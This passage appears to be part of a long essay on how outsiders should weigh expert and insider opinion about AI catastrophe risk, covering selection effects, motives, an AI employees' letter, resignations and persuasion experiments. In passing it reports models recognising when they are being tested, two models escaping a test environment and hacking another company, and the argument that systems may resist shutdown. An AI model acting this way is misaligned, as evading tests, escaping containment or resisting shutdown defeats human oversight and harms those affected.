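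Suppose experts endorse 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. One endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and endorsements from ten experts who judge independently have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That would raise an outsider's odds that the claim is true from 1:100 to about 10:1. But if all ten got the same intuition from one teacher or book, they would have agreed with each other whatever that source said. Their combined ratio would then be about 2, which would raise the outsider's odds only to about 1:50.

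Outsiders rarely know how independent a group of experts is, and even a small suspicion of a common source does a lot of damage:

| Chance that all ten took the view from one source | Likelihood ratio of ten endorsements |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 |
| 1% | 28 |
| 10% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 100% | 2 |

The ratio falls so fast because independent experts seldom agree completely. With these numbers, ten of them would all endorse a true claim 11 percent of the time, and a false one about once in 10,000 times. So when ten experts all endorse a false claim, the reason is nearly always a common source. A split can be stronger evidence than unanimity, because experts who disagree can't all be repeating one source. If eight endorsed the claim and two refused, the ratio would be about 28. An outsider who puts the chance of a common source at 10 percent should therefore have more confidence in a claim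 that eight of ten experts endorse than in one that all ten endorse.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told reporters that his colleagues there spoke of "endgame" and "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He offered this as evidence of a consensus that the next year or two will be decisive. The shared vocabulary also suggests that the colleagues talk to one another a great deal, so they may not have reached that view independently.

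Engineers who dismiss the danger also share influences. Thousands of them took similar courses, work on similar products and have heard the same jokes about killer robots, so counting them is no better than counting safety researchers. It is more useful to ask a few people on each side when they reached their view and what they had read by then. Someone who began to worry about losing control of software while working in computer security, before meeting anyone in AI safety, adds more evidence than the tenth member of a reading group.

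### When a trained intuition is evidence

A shared intuition can still be strong evidence if it is reliable. Ten nurses who trained on the same ward may add little to one another's evidence, but if they learned there to recognise a sick baby, one nurse's hunch might have a likelihood ratio of 20. Four independent novices with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 16.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when such hunches deserve trust in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or make long-range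 political forecasts mostly don't, but they may feel just as sure of themselves, so Kahneman and Klein advise against judging a hunch by the expert's confidence in it.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease himself and his predictions usually came true.

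AI researchers meet the conditions for reliable intuition on some questions. Someone who trains models learns within days or weeks whether a change made them better. Coxon spent about three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, so his sense of how fast models are improving deserves some weight. It could still be wrong, since programmers have misjudged how much AI tools speed up even their own work. But nobody has practiced predicting what a system far more capable than people would do, because no such system exists. Researchers who feel that it would escape control have therefore had no feedback on that intuition, and neither has LeCun, who feels that it wouldn't.

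Insiders' reports of what they have seen are also worth more than their hunches. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models now recognise when researchers are testing them, and that people who work with the models see this daily. Researchers elsewhere can look for the same behaviour. Coxon infers from observations like this one that such systems may end humanity, but an outsider can accept the observation without the inference.

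### Who joins a field and who leaves

Suppose a thousand students hear an argument. Fifty find it compelling and go to work on the problem, and the other 950 do something else. An outsider who polls the field ten years later finds that all fifty specialists accept the argument. If 600 students had been persuaded and joined, the poll would also have shown unanimous agreement. When everyone who agrees joins the field and everyone else stays out, agreement inside it is guaranteed whether or not the argument is sound. The informative figure is the share of people who agreed after hearing the argument, which is 5 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second.

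Philosophy of religion shows how hard that share is to recover. Hanna's figures on its mostly theist specialists come from a 2009 survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers report in *What do philosophers believe?* In that survey, 72.3 percent of the specialists were theists, compared with 11.6 percent of other philosophers. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, lists two later surveys that also found large gaps, 73.1 against 23.9 percent and 60.5 against 15 percent.

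Selection alone could produce gaps like these. Of the 931 philosophers in the 2009 figures, 47 specialised in religion. The percentages imply that about 34 of those specialists were theists, as were about 103 of the other philosophers. If nobody ever changed their mind, about a quarter of the theists and under 2 percent of the rest must have chosen the specialty. That difference is large but not absurd. De Cruz points out that people who like sport are also more likely to find the philosophy of sport relevant.

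To learn more about whether belief or specialty came first, De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and whether their beliefs had changed. She analysed 139 responses, 61 percent of them from theists. About 44 percent of respondents mentioned their upbringing or their religious identity and experience as a reason for specialising, 33 percent mentioned philosophical interest, and only 7 percent said that they wanted to defend or spread a faith. Many of them therefore seem to have held their beliefs before they specialised, though they did not necessarily enter the field to promote them.

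The changes of belief are harder to interpret. Seventeen respondents had gone from religious belief to unbelief or agnosticism, and thirteen had gone the other way. These totals don't show that studying the arguments favours atheism, because there were far more believers to begin with, so more of them could leave. De Cruz gives enough detail to estimate rates of change for 118 respondents who were theists, atheists or agnostics when they answered, and those rates favour theism. About 86 seem to have started as believers, and 12 of them (14 percent) had lost their belief. Of the 32 who seem to have started as nonbelievers, 11 (34 percent) had come to believe.

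That result isn't reliable either. Philosophers who lost their faith may also have lost interest in the subject, so De Cruz's survey would have missed them, and some who found faith may have entered the field because of it. The numbers are also small, and many of the changes happened while the respondents were still undergraduates. A better test would use a record of everyone who studied the arguments seriously, with their beliefs before and after, but nobody kept one.

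*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* uses a similar figure, 69.5 percent, to argue that the atheism of most philosophers doesn't show that the relevant experts have rejected God. That is correct, and its author grants that believers are more likely to choose the field. But if selection explains much of the specialists' theism, their majority is weak evidence for God too. An outsider should give less weight to both headcounts and examine the arguments.

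AI safety has one advantage over philosophy of religion here. Few people grow up in families that believe AI will kill everyone, so most safety researchers must have responded to something they read or saw. A response to an argument is better evidence than an inherited belief. But the outsider also needs to know about the people who read the same material and were not persuaded. A machine-learning student who thinks the idea is nonsense is unlikely to spend years as a dissident in AI safety. She will work on something else, such as recommender systems, and nobody will record that she heard the argument and rejected it.

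Selection affects the calmer groups as well. A forecaster who decides that the risk is high may give up forecasting to work on it, and an engineer who becomes frightened may quit. The engineers still building more capable models are then calmer, on average, than all the engineers who have ever done the job. A university that teaches a course on AI risk could help separate the effects of learning from those of selection. It could ask every student to estimate the risk as a probability at the start of the course, at the end and five years later, and follow up with those who dropped out.

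### Arguments that nobody looked for

Selection affects which arguments a community collects as well as who joins it. Suppose there are 100 sound considerations about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, 40 for and 60 against. A community of worried researchers looks for the supporting ones, so it finds half of those and a tenth of the others. A newcomer who reads everything the community has written will see 20 considerations for and 6 against. All 26 are sound and nobody has hidden anything, but the newcomer will get the mistaken impression that most considerations support the claim.

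If the newcomer knew what fraction of the arguments on each side had been found, they could divide by it: 20 divided by one half is 40, and 6 divided by one tenth is 60. In practice nobody knows these fractions, but a rough substitute is to watch what happens when someone new starts looking on the neglected side. If every new critic raises objections that specialists answered years ago, the search has probably gone far enough, but if even one finds a serious gap, there are probably others. Thorstad's bank-robbery objection is some evidence of a gap, although Carlsmith had already stated the step it attacks as a separate premise and given it a probability.

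Unequal searching also helps explain why insiders so often win arguments in person. The insider has answered each objection dozens of times, while the critic may have only just thought of it. Christian apologists and Marxists also find that they beat every opponent they meet, as do biologists who debate creationists, and the biologists are right. Winning these arguments is therefore only weak evidence that a group is correct, though it is no evidence that the group is mistaken.

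Some worried researchers suspect a bias in the other direction. Anyone who found an easy way to build a lethal AI system would have good reason to keep it secret, so the most frightening arguments may be missing from public debate. Even if they are, an outsider cannot give weight to arguments that nobody will show, especially since a crank can also claim to have secret arguments.

Selection also affects the evidence for claims about rapid economic transformation. AI companies employ many people to find tasks that their models do well, and far fewer to find failures that customers haven't noticed. An economist who relied on company announcements would read about hundreds of successes, many of them real, and could still badly overestimate how much of the economy the models are ready to take over.

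### Why "they would say that" is a weak objection

Outsiders who distrust a group of insiders usually suspect a motive before they think of selection. They may think the insiders are lying, or that they are engaging in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion they want for other reasons, such as money, status or belonging.

Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Employees of AI companies often hold shares in them. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share offering in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and that private investors had reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. At those valuations, even a tiny holding can be worth a fortune. Executives raising money also benefit if investors believe AI will soon do most human work.

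Safety researchers need grants and salaries that might disappear if the danger turned out to be small. Many of them could earn more by building the systems they worry about, so money is a poor explanation of why they joined the field. It may better explain why they stay, along with their friends' good opinion and the flattering thought that they are trying to save the world. Academic critics seldom have the backing of trillion-dollar companies, but one who has told audiences for ten years that AI is mostly hype would be embarrassed to change position. An engineer who loves the work has an obvious reason not to conclude that it may kill people.

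A cynic can find a motive for any statement. If an AI company warns of catastrophe, the cynic can say that it is boasting about the power of its product, and if it announces that its product is safe, the cynic can say that it is protecting its profits. Because this kind of explanation fits both announcements equally well, neither announcement confirms it.

Even a well-founded suspicion about an expert's motives is not evidence that the expert is wrong. If an executive would warn of catastrophe whether or not it was coming, the warning should not change our estimate of the danger in either direction. It would be a reason to lower the estimate only if executives were more likely to warn when there was nothing to fear.

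American courts generally exclude hearsay, but they make an exception when the absent speaker said something so damaging to his own interests that a reasonable person would have said it only if he believed it. In the AI dispute, the equivalent would be an executive telling investors that progress had stalled, a safety researcher advising a funder to stop paying for her specialty because the problem had turned out to be easy, or a professional sceptic publicly retracting a decade of scepticism. Such statements are rare, and each deserves more attention than many predictable ones because self-interest doesn't easily explain it.

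Extinction warnings from AI companies are hard to classify in this way because, as with Hubinger's, people disagree about whether they help or hurt the company. If the warnings are marketing, as cynics say, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. According to International Business Times, Coxon claims the reverse, that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Accounts from other former employees or internal messages disclosed in lawsuits could confirm or contradict this.

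### The letter from AI company employees

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automating AI research might make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work.

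*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) makes the employees' letter sound stronger than it was. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted the ability to slow down if necessary and did not call for a pause. This affects how much the signatures are worth, because it is much easier to agree that the ability to slow down would be useful than to agree to use it.

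The letter's existence does little to decide between a cynical and a sincere account of it, because both predict it. On the cynical account, the letter let employees advertise how close their companies are to something extraordinary, without committing anyone to build it more slowly. On the sincere account, the employees were frightened and made the only useful request, which was for a way to slow everyone. If one company slows down alone, it loses its place and its competitors carry on.

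The risk people took by signing is only slightly more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter in statements to CNN, so their staff risked little. Meta declined to comment. A junior engineer there may have needed some courage to sign, though it must have helped that Meta AI's chief scientist had signed.

The fact that fierce rivals signed the same text is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because their incentives are similar. All of them sell frontier AI, and all might benefit from rules that keep newcomers out. It isn't obvious which of them a coordinated slowdown would help. It could preserve the leader's advantage or give the laggards time to catch up, so a cynic could again explain a signature from any of them as self-interest.

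The signatures aren't 1,171 independent judgements. Everyone signed the same text, many employees could see their bosses' names on it, and it appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The incident is evidence, but an outsider who has already taken it into account should not count it again for every signature. The total also leaves out everyone who read the letter and chose not to sign.

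The personal comments on the letter show how much the signatories disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the point at which AI systems start building ever better AI systems to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and thinks survival depends on coordinating to slow the race towards it. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. This variety is mildly reassuring, because people just repeating a slogan would probably give more similar reasons. But it also means that signing the letter does not show agreement with Gao's view of the danger.

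The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says the letter shows unmistakably that many employees are terrified of what may happen next. He also praises its drafters for not spelling out the full extent of the threat, so that people could sign without accepting a particular view of the risk. But this undermines his first claim, because wording that attracted more signatures also made each one weaker evidence of terror. The letter still shows that more than a thousand employees of the companies concerned, including many of their leaders, were willing to say in public that losing control is a real risk, so it is no longer plausible that only a fringe within these companies takes the idea seriously.

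### Calls for regulation

When executives ask governments to regulate them, outsiders tend to suspect them of trying to burden competitors. This is reasonable, because a company with billions in revenue can afford lawyers and auditors that a small rival can't. The request can also postpone any real constraint if the government responds by promising to study the matter. But an executive who feared the technology, and believed that one company stopping by itself would achieve nothing, would ask for regulation too.

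An executive's policy proposals can help show whether the executive is sincere. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an international standards body, and Gold reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea. Endorsing a body that doesn't exist yet requires no sacrifice. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei later published a five-part plan for AI legislation along with steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. Steps already taken are better evidence than proposals, but they suggest very little if Anthropic would have taken them anyway. They suggest that Amodei means what he says if they delayed a product or gave outsiders the power to embarrass the company.

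Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has also warned in an essay that people may not be able to keep control of AI systems that improve themselves without limit. He said in the same essay that the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, which is good news for Meta's investors. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Wang criticised the industry's "default path" but did not say whether Meta is on it. His warning would have been more persuasive if he had named something Meta would stop doing.

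An outsider can look for the same kind of evidence in company lobbying. The cynic predicts that a company will praise regulation in general and then fight each particular bill. Supporting a bill that would hurt the company more than its competitors goes against that prediction.

### Resignations

Coxon's resignation cost him money. He told Mills that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Mills notes that researchers who had earlier resigned from other companies over safety did so after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. They still gave up future pay. But Coxon could have made the same speech two months later and kept some of the money, and a person who was only pretending to be afraid would probably have waited.

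He did keep shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. In November he told an audience at Stanford that they were "blood money" but that he liked money. After people mocked him for this, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, The Standard reports. A cynic might add that his resignation post had more than 115 million views within a couple of days, and that he now hopes to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in AI safety, where raising the alarm would not hurt his career.

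Some of what he said slightly weakened his own story, which makes the rest of his account easier to believe. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Someone who only wanted attention would have had an obvious reason to say the opposite. He also said that current models pose no risk of extinction.

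Coxon is very probably sincere, but giving up money is evidence only of his sincerity, not of his skill at forecasting. Some of William Miller's followers left their crops in the fields in 1844 because they sincerely but wrongly believed they wouldn't need them. If the honest opinion of a researcher like Coxon has a likelihood ratio of 2, then even complete proof of his honesty can only bring his statement up to a ratio of 2, however much money he gave up.

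News coverage also creates a selection effect. Suppose the leading companies employ 10,000 people, and one in a thousand would quit over a frightening idea even if it were false. There would be ten dramatic resignations without any real danger, and journalists would interview all ten but not the thousands who stayed. An outsider should therefore pay more attention to the rate of resignations than to how striking any one of them is, and should ask whether the rate rises among the people who see the most capable models first.

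Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, which had not happened with the earlier resignations. One of them, Hubinger, agreed that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone, and added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These endorsements answer the worry that Coxon was merely more excitable than everyone else at the company. They do less to answer the worry that they all share one intuition, since Hubinger was replying to Coxon and the two had worked at the same company.

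Agreement between people with opposite incentives can help rule out motive as an explanation. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. The protesters want to stop Anthropic's work and Hubinger is paid to help it succeed, yet they all think such systems could be catastrophic. No single financial motive explains their agreement. It could still come from a common source, because many of the protesters and employees have read the same few books.

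## Experiments: what happens when outsiders hear the arguments

How much outsiders' doubts count against the case for AI catastrophe depends on how often people accept the case after hearing it. Several groups have tried to measure this since 2022. Most of their studies are small, and many of the people who ran them are themselves worried about AI.

An acceptance rate also means little unless we know how many people would accept a bad argument presented equally well. Almost none of the studies tested this.

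### A poll with a decoy

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling in 2024. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main round. They first estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one of ten arguments for the danger, or a decoy, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate.

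In the main round, 20 percent of people (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15 percent (roughly 75) lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect, chance would produce a split between raising and lowering at least this uneven about 7 percent of the time, so the poll is only weak evidence that the arguments had any effect.

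The decoy was introduced in the same way as the real arguments, as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it came third from the bottom at raising their estimates. It's more likely that many people gave a rating without weighing what they had read than that the real arguments are as bad as the decoy. Even someone who rejects all ten ought to notice that a point about music is irrelevant. One reader, for example, rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

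Counterarguments seem to have mattered more than the arguments. In the first round, which listed a few objections under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them, a split that chance would rarely produce. When the researchers removed the objections in later rounds, estimates rose on average. They didn't randomly assign people to see the objections, so something else may have differed between the rounds. A reader of the results suggested adding a reply to each objection, which might cancel or reverse the objections' effect. Scott Alexander's opinion shifted back and forth in much the same way when he read Velikovsky and his critics.

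The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, possibly because respondents deferred to the experts. The text gave 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction, while the median respondent across the poll started at 11 percent. Someone who starts at 11 percent and trusts experts who say 5 percent should lower their estimate. The result therefore may not show that people distrust experts, or that campaigners fail to persuade when they publicise statements by famous scientists.

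The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to make catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI systems as powerful new agents, which are closer to Carlsmith's premises, did less well. Each argument had only around 45 readers, so the exact order is unreliable. Still, a person can become more worried about AI without accepting the argument that most worries safety researchers.

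Even the starting figures are unreliable. The mean was 24 percent, more than twice the median. People also gave substantially lower answers when they chose from buttons than when they used a slider or typed a number, perhaps because a button marked "less than 1 percent" made a low answer seem acceptable. A shift of 1.3 points is hard to interpret when the layout of a form can change the answers that much.

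### A book talk at Harvard

Opinions shifted more at a live event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what attendees thought before and after.

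About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which the paper summarises as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. The ranges make the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents gave the same answer both times.

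Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what inferential distance predicts, since an hour of explanation should help most when the listener has the most steps to cover. But the people who had already heard a great deal arrived with about the same estimates as the newcomers. If hearing the case raised people's estimates permanently, theirs should have been higher. Perhaps the effect of what they had heard earlier wore off, or perhaps newcomers who spend an evening at a talk with this title are already as worried as people who have followed the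 subject for years.

Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, both downward, and that could easily be chance. The other eight keeping their answers doesn't count against Soares, because someone who already knows an argument has taken it into account, and hearing it again shouldn't change their estimate whether they accept it or not. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded to Kestin's objection that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values, but two people are too few to test that.

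Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up. The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the hypothesis that 29 in 35 is the true rate over the hypothesis that up and down were equally likely. This shows that the evening moved people, but it doesn't measure the strength of the case for doom, because the ratio would have been just as large if Soares had talked them into something false.

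It is also hard to know how far these results apply to other people. Before the talk, 93 percent of the 89 participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70 percent of American voters and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. For the question about risk, participants were told to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers. They gave their second answers just after listening to a speaker who is an author of the paper and plainly hoped for high answers. They rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk, when those who had just learned a lot might have remembered knowing less than they did.

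No second audience heard an equally good speaker argue that the danger is exaggerated. If that speaker would have moved the same crowd down by six points, the rise is weak evidence for Soares's argument.

### Researchers who had not met the argument

Machine-learning researchers are loosely insiders, but Field found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

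Gates put two arguments to the researchers, that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed tended to say that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, that testing would catch it, or that nobody would give a system such a badly chosen objective. These objections address particular premises, so they are more useful to an outsider than a general feeling that the idea is science fiction.

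Some of the researchers changed their minds as they talked. Of 30 who said at some point that AI would never reach general human ability, 9 also gave a date by which it might. Gates asked 58 people whether the conversation had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41 percent) said yes. But Gates added the question only in later interviews and tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 interviewees had changed their minds, the share would be 25 percent.

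Five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it led them to do something new at work. These results are much better than those from a paragraph on a web form. A long conversation can address a listener's own objections, and these listeners had the background to follow the answers. But Gates didn't collect probabilities before and after, so "a lasting effect" could mean a large change in someone's estimate of the risk or just a new interest in the subject. People who liked the interviewer may also have overstated the effect out of politeness.

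*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports a related pilot study, in which about 28 researchers who had published conference papers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each. Jacob Steinhardt's essays on how AI systems change as they grow ranked first. A talk by Carlsmith on the argument from power-seeking ranked near the bottom, as did an essay by Ajeya Cotra on how systems trained by current methods could end up with the wrong goals. The researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and appeals to fear, and wanted empirical evidence and authors who did AI research themselves.

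The study's organisers lean towards the view that Carlsmith and Cotra should have written for a different audience. But a commenter noticed that the two unpopular pieces were also the most direct about existential risk. Readers may have agreed with Steinhardt more because he claimed less. If so, better writing would help only so much, because readers disliked the conclusion itself. We can't tell from the ratings, since nobody measured whether any of the texts changed a reader's estimate of the risk.

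The study has other weaknesses. Everyone received the texts in the same order with the authors' names attached, so fatigue or a famous name could have affected the scores. The second most popular item was a talk by Gates, who helped run the study.

### The Munk debate

In these studies only one side had an advocate, but a debate in Toronto in June 2023 gave each side two. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against. Two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and 92 percent said they were open to changing their minds.

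Few audience members changed their minds. Munk Debates records a 3 percent swing to LeCun and Mitchell and declares them the winners, because the series awards victory to the side that gains votes. Global Nerdy puts the gain at 4 percent, and an early count put it at 6. On any of these figures, a clear majority still agreed with the losing side.

The swing may not reflect any change of mind. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. If 67 percent of the audience supported the motion throughout, but half of the supporters replied to the email and 57 percent of the opponents did, the motion's share of the vote would have fallen to 64 percent.

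The motion was also vague enough for people with very different beliefs to vote the same way. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of extinction might reasonably call AI an existential threat, and so might someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain. On the opposing side, LeCun accepted that machines could come to surpass people but expected engineers to keep them under control, while Mitchell thought such machines were a long way off. People could have voted for their side for either reason.

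### Belief and mobilisation

Campaigners care less about what probabilities people assign than about whether people will act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked highest, closely followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last.

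This method produces only a ranking, so one theme must come last even if people find all six compelling. With three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also push a whole theme down the ranking, as a line about an AI therapist did to mental health. The paper describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but its breakdown puts the theme fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

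The ranking is also weak evidence of what people believe. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. A parent can think extinction is quite possible and still be more likely to sign a petition about chatbots and children, because that problem already affects their family and a law might fix it.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that much of the public may be unable to engage with the message because reminders of death make people defensive. This explanation deserves some suspicion. They work for campaigning and policy organisations and accept that the danger is real, and their explanation would conveniently mean that public indifference is no evidence against the argument. Their own results also don't fit it well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction bring death to mind too, but did better than messages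 about existential risk. So did messages about children, although people in the focus groups kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

The public also seems able to take in a warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harms or a benefit. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, which still worried them more. But a headline contains hardly any argument, so the people who became more concerned can't have been responding to the quality of an argument.

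### What persuasiveness measures

A very skilled persuader may be able to win people over to almost anything. The best evidence on how far skill alone can go comes from experiments on a different question, whether AI systems can out-argue people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four such experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026 (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

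The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's views 8.3 points more than the comparison chat did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. The positions were the same in every case, so the difference in conversions came from the persuaders and is not evidence that the positions were right.

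The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. An AI system answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Slowing them down also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

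Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was only 0.05. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people felt that they had learned as much from them. An outsider's feeling of being convinced after such a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the persuader is right, with a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

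The experiments tested arguments about British policy, not extinction. Often nobody can say which position on a policy is true, so the experiments don't show that false conclusions win as easily as true ones. But if the number of claims matters this much, it should affect the AI dispute too. A book will be more persuasive if it argues for catastrophe with dozens of examples, and so will a company if it announces a new success every week. A long argument may even become more convincing as it becomes less likely to be right, because each added step is another claim that can impress the listener but could also be wrong.

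AI also changed what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while an AI system increased it by 21 pence.

Most of this persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Nobody has reported a follow-up survey of the Harvard audience, but if it kept the same share of its six-point rise as the people who had talked to an AI system, about one point would be left by the following winter.

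A better test of the case for catastrophe would use an improved version of the decoy from AI Impacts. Researchers could recruit several hundred economists and lawyers and randomly assign them to read either the real case or an equally polished one with a serious hidden flaw. Both groups would see the best objections and replies, and would give their estimates again six months later. If 30 percent accepted the real case and 25 percent accepted the flawed one, each acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, enough to raise someone's confidence in the case from 50 percent to about 55. If the figures were 30 and 5, the ratio would be 6, and outsiders' opinions would be much stronger evidence.

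### Which outsiders are persuaded

The general public is also convinced, at least if being convinced means thinking that the danger is real. Before reading any argument, the median American in the AI Impacts poll gave an 11 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent, according to Kestin and Soares. The questions differed, since the poll asked people to suppose that humanity does develop very advanced AI, and entering a number in a web form doesn't commit respondents to acting on it. One commenter on the poll thought the world would look quite different if ordinary people really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Still, there is no sign that the public needs special training to find the danger plausible.

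Far fewer people outside the field seem to think catastrophe is likely, and a short argument doesn't change that. The people whose views changed most were newcomers who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and most AI researchers would call their final estimates far too high. Machine-learning researchers who discussed the subject with an interviewer often took the problem more seriously afterward, but they remained divided about whether the arguments were right.

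People who already know the case well hardly change their views when they hear it again. There were too few Harvard experts to show this on their own, but forecasters who spent eight weeks debating the question with worried experts also barely changed their estimates. Inferential distance is therefore a poor explanation of the forecasters' doubts.

This evidence doesn't include the economists, lawyers and officials whose opinion might be most useful, except for any who happened to be in the audience at Harvard or Toronto. So no experiment supports either the advocates' claim that such people would agree if they understood the arguments or the sceptics' claim that they have understood them and weren't impressed.

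## Surveys: which experts believe what, and why they might

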